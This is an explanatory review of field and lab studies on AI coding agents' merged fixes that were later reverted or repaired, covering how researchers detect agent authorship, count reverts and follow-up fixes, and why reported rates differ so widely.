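# Field evidence of accepted machine-generated fixes later reverted or found defective

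## What is a wrongly accepted machine-written fix, and what traces does it leave?

A wrongly accepted machine-written fix is a code change that an AI system wrote and a person approved, but that does not correctly repair the fault. Such a system, usually called a coding agent, uses a large language model to read a description of a problem and the project's code, edit the code, run the tests and propose the result to the project's maintainers. If the maintainers accept a faulty fix, the mistake stays in the code and may come to light later, when somebody undoes, repairs or rewrites the change. Software projects keep a detailed record of changes to their code, and much of that record is public, so researchers have searched it for these mistakes.

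### One small fix

In an invented example, an online shop's program shows the average customer rating on each product page. The developers use the program Git to keep the code in a repository, which stores the files and all their earlier versions. A commit is one saved set of changes, with an author's name, a time and a short message. The version history is the sequence of commits, and anyone can use it to find which commit last changed a given line.

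A customer reports that the page crashes for products nobody has rated yet. A developer hands the report to an agent. The agent finds the function below and adds the two marked lines.

```python
def average_rating(ratings):
    if len(ratings) == 0:      # added by the agent
        return None            # added by the agent
    valid = [r for r in ratings if r is not None]
    return sum(valid) / len(valid)
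```

The old version crashed because it divided by the number of ratings, which is zero for a new product. The new version stops early if the list is empty. The agent also writes an automated test, a small piece of code that calls the function with an empty list and checks the answer. Then it opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that other people can review before they enter the project. All the project's tests pass. A reviewer reads the two new lines, finds them sensible and approves them, and a maintainer merges the pull request into the project's code.

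Some weeks later another product page crashes. Two customers had rated this product and both withdrew their ratings, which the program stores as blank entries. The list is not empty, so it passes the agent's check. The next line removes the blanks, which leaves an empty list, and the function divides by zero again. The agent should have checked `valid`, the list after the blanks are removed.

Real agent pull requests can go through much the same steps. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) reproduces one from GitHub, the website where many projects keep their repositories. GitHub's agent, Copilot, received a problem report, wrote a patch and opened a pull request with a detailed description. A human reviewer commented, and the agent responded with another commit and a reply.

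The agent's change in the shop is a plausible but incorrect fix. It looks right and passes the available tests, but it does not correctly repair the fault (or, in other cases, it breaks something else). In research on automated repair, "plausible" means only that a patch compiles and passes the relevant tests, and *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way. Passing is stronger evidence of a correct fix when the tests are thorough. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) took plausible patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub problem reports, and searched for inputs on which they behaved differently from the reference fixes. On average, it found such differences in 29.6% of the patches. The study labels these "suspicious" rather than wrong, which is fair because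 a reference fix may not be the only correct one. The figure comes from repair tools of early 2025 or before.

Overacceptance is the reviewer's part of the problem. It means approving machine-written changes that should have been rejected or sent back. The shop's reviewer seems to have made this mistake. The line that discards blanks is directly below the agent's check, and a careful reader could have asked what happens when it discards everything. Still, some maintainers would reply that the agent fixed the reported crash and that withdrawn ratings are a separate, older bug. Anyone who counts incorrect fixes has to settle such disagreements case by case.

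### From a wrong change to a record

Repositories don't record whether a change was wrongly approved. When a maintainer merges a wrong change, researchers can count it only if somebody notices the fault and repairs it, and the repair includes enough information to link it to the original change. Some cases are lost at each of these steps.

Evidence of wrongly accepted fixes is first lost at the merge. If a reviewer approves a wrong change but nobody merges it, the project's code will show no trace of it. A merge also does not prove that a person reviewed the change. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a count in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review.

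Then somebody has to run into the fault. In the shop, this takes a product that has lost all its ratings, and a small shop might never have one. Many agent changes also go into projects with few people to notice a fault. In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) sampled pull requests from June to August 2025 and looked at how many stars each repository had. GitHub users give stars to bookmark projects they like. About 75% of the pull requests from OpenAI's agent Codex went to repositories with no stars, against 40.5% of those by people. Stars are a crude measure of use, but a fault in a program that only its owner runs has a good chance of staying hidden.

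A fault may go unrepaired even after someone notices it. The person who sees the crash may reload the page and move on, or the developers may decide the case is too rare to fix. They may also remove the whole ratings feature, and the fault with it, before anyone writes a fix.

Researchers also lose cases in the last step, linking the repair to its cause, which is the one step they control. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues started from merged pull requests and searched for a later one that might have corrected each of them. The later pull request had to merge in the same repository within 30 days, be of type "fix", and change at least one of the same files, not counting files such as changelogs that nearly every pull request changes. They acknowledge that this rule misses repairs made in different files, repairs that take longer than 30 days, and repairs included in pull requests of another type.

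The same rule also catches too much, because two pull requests can touch one file for unrelated reasons. So two people labelled a sample of 50 pairs by hand, and a language model, which the team tested against human labels, judged the rest. The question each time was whether the later change fixed the specific change that the earlier one had introduced. Of the agent pull requests with at least one candidate, only about one in five had a fix that passed this check. (The agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025.)

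The arithmetic of the chain is simple. Write *W* for the number of wrong changes that enter a project, *n* for the share of them that somebody notices, *r* for the share of noticed faults that somebody repairs, and *l* for the share of repairs that a researcher manages to link. The number of genuine records is then

*W* × *n* × *r* × *l*.

If there are 100 wrong changes and half remain after each of three steps, 12 or 13 are left at the end. A researcher who sees only those cannot calculate the original number without knowing the share that remained after each step, and the repository does not contain those shares. Any false links add to the number the researcher sees.

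A wrongly accepted fix can leave four kinds of record. A revert is a later change that undoes an earlier one, as when the shop's developers take the agent's two lines out again. A follow-up fix corrects a fault that a merged change introduced or left behind, as when a second pull request makes the function check `valid`. Rewriting is any later change to or deletion of the merged lines, and researchers measure it as churn (the share of recent code that developers soon rewrite or delete) or as code survival (how long the lines stay unchanged). The fourth record is a traced defect, which researchers find by starting with a bug fix and searching the version history for the earlier change that introduced the bug.

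Researchers mostly use SZZ, a family of algorithms, for that backward search. SZZ often uses `git blame`, the Git command that reports which commit last changed each line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes both.

The same repair can leave several of these records or hardly any. If the shop's developer corrects the function by editing the agent's check, the repair is a follow-up fix, it counts as rewriting, and `git blame` traces the edited lines to the agent's commit. If the developer instead leaves the check alone and adds a second one below it for the case where `valid` is empty, the function works equally well, but the agent's lines are unchanged. A survival study then counts those lines as healthy code, and a search that starts from the lines a fix altered has none to trace.

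A revert or rewrite does not always mean the code was faulty. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick*, read 500 commits that reverted agents' code. The reasons included code that did not work, but also overengineering and trouble with dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on). Rewrites are even more ambiguous, because developers often change good code to add features. For this reason, Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, sort later changes to merged lines by purpose and report bug fixes separately.

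### What a laboratory can know

An experiment does not need the chain, because the experimenter can know in advance which patches are wrong and can make sure that a person examines them.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) secures the first with hidden tests. Participants repair Python programs with security holes, sometimes with an AI assistant and sometimes without, and can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. When they submit a patch, the platform runs a second set that they never see, which attacks the same weakness in other ways. The team calls a patch that passes the visible tests without removing the root cause a "fake fix". Patches already known to be correct must pass every hidden test, and the original faulty program must fail it. In the shop example, a hidden test with two withdrawn ratings would have exposed the agent's patch immediately.

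So far the team have run only a pilot with eight PhD students. It produced two fake fixes in 16 submissions without AI help and none in 16 with it, which is far too little data to support a conclusion. The study also has participants write patches, whereas overacceptance concerns people who judge them.

The experiment by Iannone and colleagues provides the second kind of knowledge. They showed 125 people, 111 master's students and 14 professionals, four real security holes with two plausible patches for each. The participants rated every patch on criteria that included whether it removed the hole and whether it kept the program's existing functions intact. They then picked the better of the two and explained why. Each choice therefore has a known reader and a written reason, which most merges lack. But the participants had to pick one patch from each pair and could not reject both, so the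 experiment measures which patch people prefer, not how often they would accept a bad one.

The false approval rate would show how well reviewers catch defects. It is the number of defective changes they approve divided by all the defective changes they see, including those they stop. Field studies usually divide by the number of merged changes instead, good and bad together. A low rate of later fixes among merged changes could mean that reviewers catch most defects, but it could equally mean that the agents rarely made mistakes or that few people noticed the mistakes they made.

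### How researchers recognise machine authorship

To study these fixes in real projects, researchers first need to know which changes a machine wrote. Git stores whatever author name it receives and has no separate field for AI, so researchers depend on marks that the agents leave.

The clearest mark is a bot account, such as `devin-ai-integration[bot]`, which Cognition's agent Devin uses to open pull requests. Other agents can be identified by the name of the branch, the separate line of work in which a contributor prepares a change. Codex, for example, starts its branch names with `codex/`. Anthropic's agent Claude Code adds a co-author line, which credits a second author and reads "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Some agents also leave message signatures, stock phrases such as "Generated with Claude Code" in a pull request description or "Generated by Replit" in a commit message.

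Much of the field evidence relies on the AIDev dataset, which researchers assembled from such marks. An agent pull request is one that an AI coding agent wrote wholly or mainly, which in AIDev means, in practice, one that carries the right mark. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presented the first version, with 456,535 agent pull requests up to 22 June 2025. The enlarged version, which Li and colleagues described in 2026, holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories and 72,189 developers, up to 1 August 2025.

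The table lists the search marks from the first paper. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) provides the totals per agent, and *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) provides the figures for popular repositories.

| Agent | Mark | Pull requests, all repositories | Pull requests, popular repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | branch name starting `codex/` | 814,522 | 21,799 |
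| GitHub Copilot | branch name starting `copilot/`, plus the account name | 50,447 | 4,970 |
| Cursor | branch name starting `cursor/` | 32,941 | 1,541 |
| Devin | bot account | 29,744 | 4,827 |
| Claude Code | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 5,137 | 459 |
| Total | | 932,791 | 33,596 |

"Popular" here means more than 100 stars, which leaves 2,807 repositories. For these, the dataset also includes review comments, individual commits and linked problem reports. Studies of what happens after a merge tend to use this subset, called AIDev-pop. Some of them use the same name for a stricter cutoff of 500 stars, so two papers that cite AIDev-pop may not describe the same projects. A comparison set contains 6,618 pull requests from January to June 2025 that are recorded as human-authored.

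Codex accounts for 87% of the full AIDev dataset and 65% of the popular part. OpenAI released it in May 2025, so an average across AIDev's agents largely reflects one product in its first months. The agent pull requests in the popular part run from December 2024 to July 2025, and according to Khosravani and Mockus, the dataset's May 2026 release did not extend that period. Rates from AIDev therefore may not apply to the agents of late 2026.

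The mark also applies to the pull request as a whole, and people often add their own work before the merge. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked the commits in merged pull requests from four agents, leaving out Codex because fewer than 2% of its commits carry any mark. On average, 78.8% of the commits in a pull request showed signs of an agent, and in 54.1% of the pull requests all of them did. These are minimum figures, because an agent's commit without a mark counts as human.

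Much AI use leaves no trace. Popescu and colleagues point out that users can switch off the signatures of Claude Code and Codex, and that both agents can make untraceable contributions when a developer runs them from the command line. The change then appears under the developer's own name. It may be counted in the human baseline, the changes recorded as written by people, and blur any comparison between AI and human changes.

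A search for a single kind of mark can miss most of a tool's commits. Khosravani and Mockus searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories for several kinds at once. In the October 2025 snapshot they found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, but a search for its bot account alone would have found only 28,154, or 3.3%. The full count is also a minimum. They call some tools silent because those tools leave traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits or in none. GitHub Copilot was one of these in December 2024, when 92,276 projects contained an instruction file for it but almost none of their commits mentioned it.

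Whether researchers find an agent's work depends as much on where they look as on which marks they look for. AIDev contains more than 800,000 Codex pull requests, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits with Codex's mark. They attribute this to squash merging, in which GitHub combines a pull request's commits into a single new one and the agent's name is lost. Claude Code users, by contrast, mostly commit directly and open few marked pull requests. For the months AIDev covers, searching pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where commits show that Claude Code was used.

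## How often are merged machine-written changes reverted?

If the shop's developers want to remove the agent's two lines, they can use Git's `revert` command, which creates a commit that reverses an earlier one. The new commit's standard message starts with "Revert" and the old commit's title, and includes the old commit's 40-character identifier. Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *Why are Commits being Reverted?*, searched for this message in six software projects, years before coding agents existed. The search produces few false matches and shows exactly which commit the developers undid.

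GitHub also puts a Revert button on merged pull requests. According to GitHub's *Reverting a pull request*, the button opens a new pull request that undoes the merge. GitHub names the new branch after the original pull request's number and branch, so a researcher can match the two pull requests without reading messages.

Other researchers look for the word "revert" anywhere in a title or message. This also finds reverts that developers described in their own words, but it can match changes that aren't reverts. For example, a commit titled "Revert to default settings at logout" may add a feature rather than undo an earlier change.

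All these searches miss reverts made by hand, such as when a developer deletes the agent's lines in an editor and calls the commit "Clean up ratings". They also miss partial repairs, such as when the shop's developer only changes the agent's check to use `valid`. A search for revert branches misses additional cases because developers may have to revert the individual commits with Git, which doesn't always create such a branch, if later edits conflict with the revert or the maintainers merged the original outside GitHub.

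### Reverts inside a pull request

Oukay and colleagues examined 33,580 agent pull requests containing 86,315 commits. They found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of the pull requests, ranging from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They describe the reverted changes as ones people judged unsuitable after integration, which makes 2.66% sound like the share of merged changes that maintainers later removed.

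Oukay and colleagues' revert count probably doesn't measure how often merged changes were later undone. The popular part of AIDev, whose agent pull requests run from December 2024 to July 2025, contains 33,596 pull requests, and Li and colleagues list 88,576 commits in them. Oukay and colleagues' totals are just below both numbers, so they most likely searched the commits inside each pull request. A revert there is usually a step that the agent or a person took back while the pull request was still open, though it could also belong to a pull request made to undo an earlier change. A maintainer who reverts an agent's work after the merge normally does so in a separate pull request or commit, which the list would not include.

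The denominator has the same problem. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports that maintainers merged about 24,000 of the agent pull requests in this collection. The other 9,600 or so were never merged, so nobody could revert them.

If this reading is right, some of the 2.66% reflects problems that reviewers caught before the merge. If the shop's reviewer had objected to the agent's check, and the agent had reverted its commit and tried again, the pull request would count as one with a revert even though no wrong code was merged. Copilot's high figure fits this reading, since more review gives an agent more occasions to revert its work. Among pull requests with review records, Kraishan found that Copilot's received an average of 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes, the most of the five agents.

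The reasons Oukay and colleagues found in 500 reverting commits show which faults in agents' code people noticed and cared enough to undo. Unintended side effects and overengineering were the most common reason, at 22.33%, just ahead of code that did not work correctly, at 22.13%. Poor code quality accounted for 17.71% and dependency problems for 12.47%. Incorrect code was therefore the reason in fewer than a quarter of cases, though some of the side effects must also have been bugs.

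### Reverts after the merge

In March 2026, Microsoft published a count of reverted pull requests in `dotnet/runtime`, the repository at the core of its .NET programming platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026 the maintainers merged 535 pull requests by Copilot's coding agent and later reverted three of them, or 0.6%. They reverted 33 of the 4,251 other pull requests they merged, or 0.8%. Microsoft found the reverts by searching for merged pull requests that had "revert" in the title and referred to another pull request, and it acknowledges that this may miss a few.

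With only three reverts, the 95% confidence interval for Copilot's rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%, so the true rate could be far below the others' or twice as high. The two groups also did different work. Maintainers chose fairly contained tasks for Copilot, and 65.7% of the lines it added were test code, against 49.9% in a sample of human pull requests. A bad test can mislead developers but doesn't crash anyone's program, so removing it is less urgent. The comparison group isn't purely human either, since 666 of its pull requests came from bots and many of the others involved AI on the developer's own machine.

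Much larger numbers come from Greptile, a company that sells AI code review. In *Rise of the Overnight Agents*, Gupta (2026), a co-founder of the company, used its records of customers' pull requests and matched reverts by GitHub's branch names. For every 1,000 pull requests merged between 15 March and 14 April 2026, he counted 1.19 reverts for Codex, 1.80 for Claude, 3.41 for Cursor's background agents and 3.50 for Devin. The rate for pull requests without an agent's mark, which he calls human, was 2.72.

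Gupta gives no margins of error, but his sample sizes allow a rough check. Devin had about 39 reverts among 11,131 pull requests, compared with 30 expected at the human rate. Cursor had about 25, compared with 20 expected. Chance could easily explain both differences, but it is very unlikely to explain the results for Codex (about 31 reverts, with 71 expected) or Claude (about 358, with 541 expected).

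Gupta had expected agents to do worse, and he wondered whether developers were giving them easier work. To check, he looked at developers who had opened at least three marked and three unmarked pull requests in April 2026, and compared marked with unmarked pull requests of equal size.

| Files changed | Reverts per 1,000, with agent mark | Reverts per 1,000, without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
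| 1 | 3.36 | 2.99 | +12% |
| 2–3 | 3.02 | 2.99 | about equal |
| 4–10 | 2.38 | 2.88 | −17% |
| More than 10 | 2.57 | 3.57 | −28% |

The marked pull requests were reverted more often than the unmarked ones among the smallest changes and less often among the largest. He had about 206,000 marked and 211,000 unmarked pull requests in total but does not give the number in each row. If they were spread evenly across the rows, the gap in the first row would be only about 19 reverts, which chance would often produce, and the gap in the last row would be about 50, which is harder to attribute to chance. The gap in the last row may arise because very large agent changes are often mechanical. Microsoft suggests this about its own largest Copilot pull requests, which included updates to generated code.

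Comparing the same developers removes differences between people but not between their tasks, and size is only a rough guide to difficulty. Gupta suspects that developers keep the riskier changes for themselves, and he expects that much of the code counted as human came from AI tools that left no mark. Greptile's product had reviewed every pull request in the data, so the rates may not hold for teams without such a tool. The company also has an interest in how people see agents' code, although an alarming result would arguably have served it better.

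Kraishan's rates are far higher. He followed 26,283 merged pull requests from AIDev's popular repositories for 90 days each and classed 11.5% of the human-written ones as reverted. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 10.5% for Claude Code, 11.4% for Cursor, 12.5% for Copilot and 14.5% for Devin. Only the Codex and Devin rates differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain.

Kraishan's human revert rate of 11.5% is more than 40 times Gupta's. Different projects and a longer follow-up may explain part of the gap, but the search method is the more likely cause. For each pull request, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and flagged any later commit to that file with a revert-style message, even if the commit undid some other change. Suppose an agent's pull request mainly changes a ratings file. If a colleague later changes the star icons in that file and then reverts that change,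 the agent's pull request counts as reverted too. Kraishan notes that the search also misses rewrites without a revert message, but his rates suggest that false matches matter more.

His human and agent pull requests also come from partly different projects. The human ones come from 810 repositories that also contain agent pull requests, but those repositories account for only 9,750 of the agent pull requests. The revert comparison uses 17,756 from Codex alone, so at least 8,000 of these come from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. Codex's low revert rate may partly reflect how those projects work.

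### Reverts per commit

Khosravani and Mockus counted commits rather than pull requests, so they included work that never went through a pull request. They compared commits from three tools with human commits in the same projects, using data up to autumn 2025. Developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. For Aider, an open-source tool that developers run in a terminal, the figures were 0.17% and 0.90%. Only OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents, had a higher revert rate than humans, at 1.38% against 1.03%.

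They suggest that OpenHands' result may come from its heavy use in new projects, where developers experiment more. But the human commits come from the same projects, so this explanation works only if OpenHands was used most in the projects' early, experimental months. The human rate ranges from 0.90% to 1.6% depending on which tool's projects are in the sample, so the choice of projects affects the rate about as much as whether an agent or a person wrote the commit.

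Khosravani and Mockus do not explain how they identified reverts. Their collection also lacks many of the most recent commits, and a missing revert makes a commit look sound. They argue that the ratios between AI and human rates hold up as long as the gaps affect both groups equally, which is reasonable, but the rates themselves are probably somewhat low. (The paper's defect-tracing ratios also favour the agents, though Khosravani and Mockus consider them their weakest evidence on quality.)

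### Why the rates cannot be set side by side

A hypothetical project shows how much the unit of counting matters. Agents open 100 pull requests, and the maintainers merge 70. Each pull request has two or three commits, and the merged ones contain 175 in total. In four of the 100, the agent reverts one of its own commits before the merge. After merging, the maintainers revert one whole pull request.

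A researcher who looks for reverting commits inside pull requests gets 4 out of 100, or 4%. Dividing the later revert by merged pull requests gives 1 out of 70, or 1.4%. Dividing it by merged commits gives 1 out of 175, or 0.6%, but the rate is about three times as high if the researcher counts every commit in the reverted pull request as reverted. If the maintainers use squash merging, each merged pull request becomes one commit, and the per-commit rate rises to 1.4% even though the developers behaved no differently.

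The real studies also differ in how they find reverts and how long they wait.

| Study | Counted out of | How it finds a revert | Agents | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oukay and colleagues | All agent pull requests | Reverting commit, probably inside the pull request | 0.7% (Codex) to 7.6% (Copilot) | None |
| Microsoft | Merged pull requests, one project | Title | 0.6% (Copilot) | 0.8% |
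| Gupta | Merged pull requests | Branch name | 0.12% (Codex) to 0.35% (Devin) | 0.27% |
| Kraishan | Merged pull requests, 90 days | Message of any later commit to the main file | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits | Not explained | 0.17% (Aider) to 1.38% (OpenHands) | 0.90% to 1.6% |

Codex has reported revert rates of 0.12%, 0.7% and 6.1%. Most of this roughly fiftyfold spread may come from differences in counting methods.

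Comparing agents' revert rates with the human rate within each study is safer, because the same search covered both groups. The studies also agree more on these ratios. Codex's rate was about half the human rate in Kraishan's 2025 data and slightly under half in Gupta's 2026 data. Devin's was between a quarter and a third higher than the human rate in both, although Gupta's figure alone could be due to chance. Claude's was about a third lower than the human rate, both per pull request in Gupta's data and per commit in Khosravani and Mockus's. None of these comparisons properly accounts for the tasks people give each agent, so they don't show that one agent writes better code than another. They do make it hard to argue that developers revert every agent's work more often than people's.

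### What a revert is evidence of

Developers also revert code that has nothing wrong with it. Shimagaki and colleagues sorted reverts from two Sony Mobile projects, two versions of Android and two smaller open-source projects into 13 reasons, using commit messages, review discussions and a survey of Sony's developers. Several of the reasons imply no defect in the reverted commit:

- A customer or product manager dropped a feature, so the developers removed code that worked.
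- The developers had written a temporary workaround for a supplier's bug and took it out once the supplier delivered a proper fix. Workarounds for outside components made up 17% to 31% of the reverted commits at Sony.
- The commit had to leave one release branch, sometimes because the team planned to bring it back later.
- A new version of an outside package made the code obsolete, or a feature from a supplier conflicted with one of Sony's own.
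- The commit had only added debugging messages, which nobody wanted in the released product.

The causes of reverts vary greatly by project. Outside causes, such as suppliers and changing requirements, accounted for 80% and 86% of the classified reverts in the two Sony projects. These include some faults that users reported, so not all are harmless. In Android, more than 70% had internal causes, chiefly code that did not compile or that introduced bugs. The team could classify only 47% of the reverts, largely because developers often leave no reason, and one Android developer who was asked about an old revert could not remember why it had happened.

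A revert is a strong signal because somebody with the right to change the code decided that the project was better off without this change. If they used Git's revert command or GitHub's revert button, the record shows which change they undid, but a researcher still has to work out why.

Reverts are so rare that small differences in their rate are hard to detect. Shimagaki and colleagues found that developers reverted between 1% and 5% of commits in their six projects, and the post-merge rates from Microsoft and Greptile are lower still. To distinguish a rate of 0.6% from one of 0.8% reliably (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power), a study needs about 27,000 merged pull requests in each group. Copilot had 535 merged pull requests in `dotnet/runtime` over ten months.

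Reverts can also come late, especially when users find the fault. At Sony, when developers or their testers found a bug that a commit had introduced, the median time to the revert was six days in one project and four in the other. When users reported the problem, it was 83 and 37 days. A plausible but incorrect fix has already passed the available tests, so users are more likely to be the ones who find the fault. Gupta published on 5 May 2026, so a pull request merged on 14 April had at most three weeks to be reverted and counted.

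Reverting is often the wrong remedy for a faulty bug fix. If the shop's developers removed the agent's two lines, the page would crash again for every product without a rating, and those probably outnumber the products whose ratings have all been withdrawn. A sensible developer would keep the lines and correct the check.

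## How often is a merged change followed by a bug fix?

A follow-up fix, such as the shop's corrected check, usually doesn't refer to the change it repairs, whereas a commit from Git's `revert` command does. Researchers have to infer the link, and the number of fixes they find depends heavily on their method.

### Candidates and verified fixes

The most careful count comes from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. They began with 6,774 merged agent pull requests from 891 repositories with more than 500 stars. They dropped those merged in the last 30 days of the data, because a fix might have come after the data ended. This left 4,505, merged between December 2024 and the end of June 2025. For each one, they searched for candidate fixes, which they defined as later pull requests of type "fix" that merged in the same repository within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files, not counting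 boilerplate such as changelogs.

Each pull request's type comes from AIDev, which separates fixes from features, documentation, tests and other changes. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 8,106 fixes among 33,549 agent pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories, or 24%. AIDev has a separate type for reverts, so a pull request that only undoes the agent's change may not count as a candidate.

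Of the 4,505 agent pull requests, 1,032 (22.9%) had at least one candidate fix. But when a quarter of pull requests are fixes, a busy file will often get one within a month for reasons unrelated to the agent's change.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore had readers examine the titles, descriptions and commit messages of both pull requests in each pair, along with their changes to the shared files. The readers called the later pull request a "direct fix" if it repaired wrong or incomplete behaviour that the earlier one had introduced or left behind, by changing or reverting lines the earlier one had added. Only direct fixes count as verified. In the shop example, the pull request that makes the function check `valid` is a direct fix. One that rounds the average to one decimal place is a "related touch", and one that repairs the star icons in the same file is "unrelated".

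Taken literally, the definition excludes fixes that leave the agent's lines unchanged. If the shop's developer kept the agent's check and added a second one below it, the change wouldn't count as a direct fix, even though it repairs exactly what the agent got wrong.

Two people labelled 50 pairs by hand and agreed on 45. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, judged the other 2,510 agent pairs. To test the model, one of the researchers labelled another 100 pairs, half following agents' work and half following people's. The model had called 60 of these direct fixes, and the researcher agreed on 54, a precision of 90%. Precision was the same for the pairs following agents' work as for those following people's.

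Of the 4,505 agent pull requests, 203 (4.5%) were followed by a verified bug fix. Allowing for the model's false positives lowers the rate to 4.1%. About four in five of the pull requests with a candidate fix had no verified one.

That correction doesn't account for any real fixes among the well over 2,000 pairs the model rejected. If 3% of those pairs were real fixes, they would add about 70 to the 263 that passed (some pull requests had more than one fix). So 4.1% is not necessarily closer to the truth than 4.5%.

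| Agent | Merged pull requests | With a candidate fix | With a verified fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,049 | 24.8% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 153 | 15.7% | 5.2% |
| Devin | 1,519 | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 721 | 23.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Code | 63 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| All | 4,505 | 22.9% | 4.5% |

Claude Code's rate is based on two pull requests and Cursor's on eight, so only the other three rows are very informative. An agent can look good on one measure and bad on another. Codex has the highest rate of verified fixes, but developers reverted its work less often than work by other agents or people. Perhaps Codex's mistakes were small enough to correct right away, or perhaps its users were quick to open another pull request.

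### The comparison with people

To find out whether 4.5% is high, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues repeated the procedure for human pull requests. They cut both groups off at 28 June 2025, when AIDev's human pull requests end. Verified fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent pull requests (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.34%).

They express the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happened divided by the number in which it didn't. The odds of a later bug fix are 74 / 1,938, or 0.038, for the agents and 95 / 3,968, or 0.024, for people. The ratio of these odds is about 1.6, where 1 would mean no difference. When an event is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages, which here is 1.57. The odds ratio is larger for common events. For example, if 60% of one group and 40% of another needed a fix, the percentages would differ by a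 factor of 1.5 and the odds by a factor of 2.25.

Combining the figures from all projects can mislead, because agents and people may work in different projects. The invented figures below cover two projects, and within each, changes by agents and by people need fixes equally often.

| | Agent pull requests with a fix | Human pull requests with a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Busy project | 10 of 100 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
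| Quiet project | 1 of 50 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Together | 11 of 150 (7.3%) | 6 of 220 (2.7%) |

The agents look almost three times as bad in the bottom row, only because most of their work is in the busy project. The Mantel–Haenszel method avoids this by comparing agents with people inside each project and then combining the results. In each project, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of agent pull requests with and without a fix, *c* and *d* the same for people, and *n* the total. The combined odds ratio is

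Σ(*ad*/*n*) ÷ Σ(*bc*/*n*),

where Σ means adding up over all the projects. For the invented figures, it is exactly 1.

In the real data, 218 repositories had pull requests from both groups, and the combined odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but the odds for agents could be from 10% higher to more than twice as high.

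The odds ratio for candidate fixes within repositories was 1.41. Reading the pairs widened the gap slightly, which suggests that busier files don't explain it. If agents' files had just been busier, with more unrelated fixes, reading the pairs should have narrowed the gap.

However, the comparison covers few agents. The June cutoff leaves Cursor with only four pull requests and Copilot with no verified fixes, so the result mostly describes Devin in early 2025 and Codex in its first few weeks. The comparison also does not account for the size or difficulty of the tasks.

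### Who writes the fixes

In 69.6% of the 263 verified pairs, the agent that wrote the faulty change also opened the fix. A person opened it in 27.4%, and a different agent or bot in 3.0%. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human pull requests. Excluding Codex, whose commits are rarely marked as agent-written, agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the fixes they opened.

"The same agent" here means the same product. If a developer notices a crash and asks Devin to repair it, the fix counts as Devin's. The record does not include who found the fault.

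Any study that counts only people's repairs will miss most of these fixes. Khosravani and Mockus, for example, checked how often an AI tool had made the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. This happened less often than the tools' share of all commits would predict, which they take as evidence against the idea that AI commits introduce more defects. But if agents mostly repair their own work, a count of human bug fixes would make their code look good even if it was worse.

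Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' own data probably have the opposite problem. They looked for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev, which aims to include every pull request marked as an agent's but has far fewer human ones. Only 5,044 merged human pull requests from hundreds of popular projects over six months met their conditions. Microsoft's `dotnet/runtime` alone merged 4,251 pull requests in ten months, not counting those by Copilot's agent. So AIDev must leave out most of the human pull requests in these projects, along with any fixes among them.

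Suppose 100 agent pull requests and 100 human ones each need one fix. Agents write 60 of the fixes to agents' work and 10 of the fixes to people's work, and people write the rest. If the dataset has all the agents' fixes but only half of the people's, a search will find 80 fixes to agents' work and 55 to people's. Agents' work will then seem to need 45% more fixes, although both groups need the same number. Applying the same rule to both groups doesn't correct for fixes that are missing from the data, although Takerngsaksiri and colleagues argue that it makes the comparison fair. The true odds ratio may be well below 1.62.

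AIDev's human pull requests end on 28 June, which may also exaggerate how often agents repair their own work. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own pull requests, but all of these pull requests merged too late for the comparison with people. The 30 days in which a fix could appear mostly ran past 28 June, so any repairs people made in July are missing from the data.

### Searching for the word "fix"

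Reading thousands of pairs takes effort, so many researchers instead search later commit messages for words such as "fix". Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They collected 12,749 GitHub commits, up to 2025, that contained code from AI tools, mostly ChatGPT. They identified the code largely by comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched it with human-written files from the same repositories.

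In the first version of Mao and colleagues' paper, from March 2026, an average of 0.003 fixing commits followed each AI commit within 14 days, compared with 0.001 for each human commit. Within seven days, there was no reliable difference. The threefold gap is based on only about 40 fixing commits on the AI side. Developers also rarely returned to any of this code. The paper's measure of files touched again within 90 days was 0.020 for AI commits and 0.003 for human ones. If developers return to the AI files several times as often for any reason, more of their later commits will also contain the word "fix".

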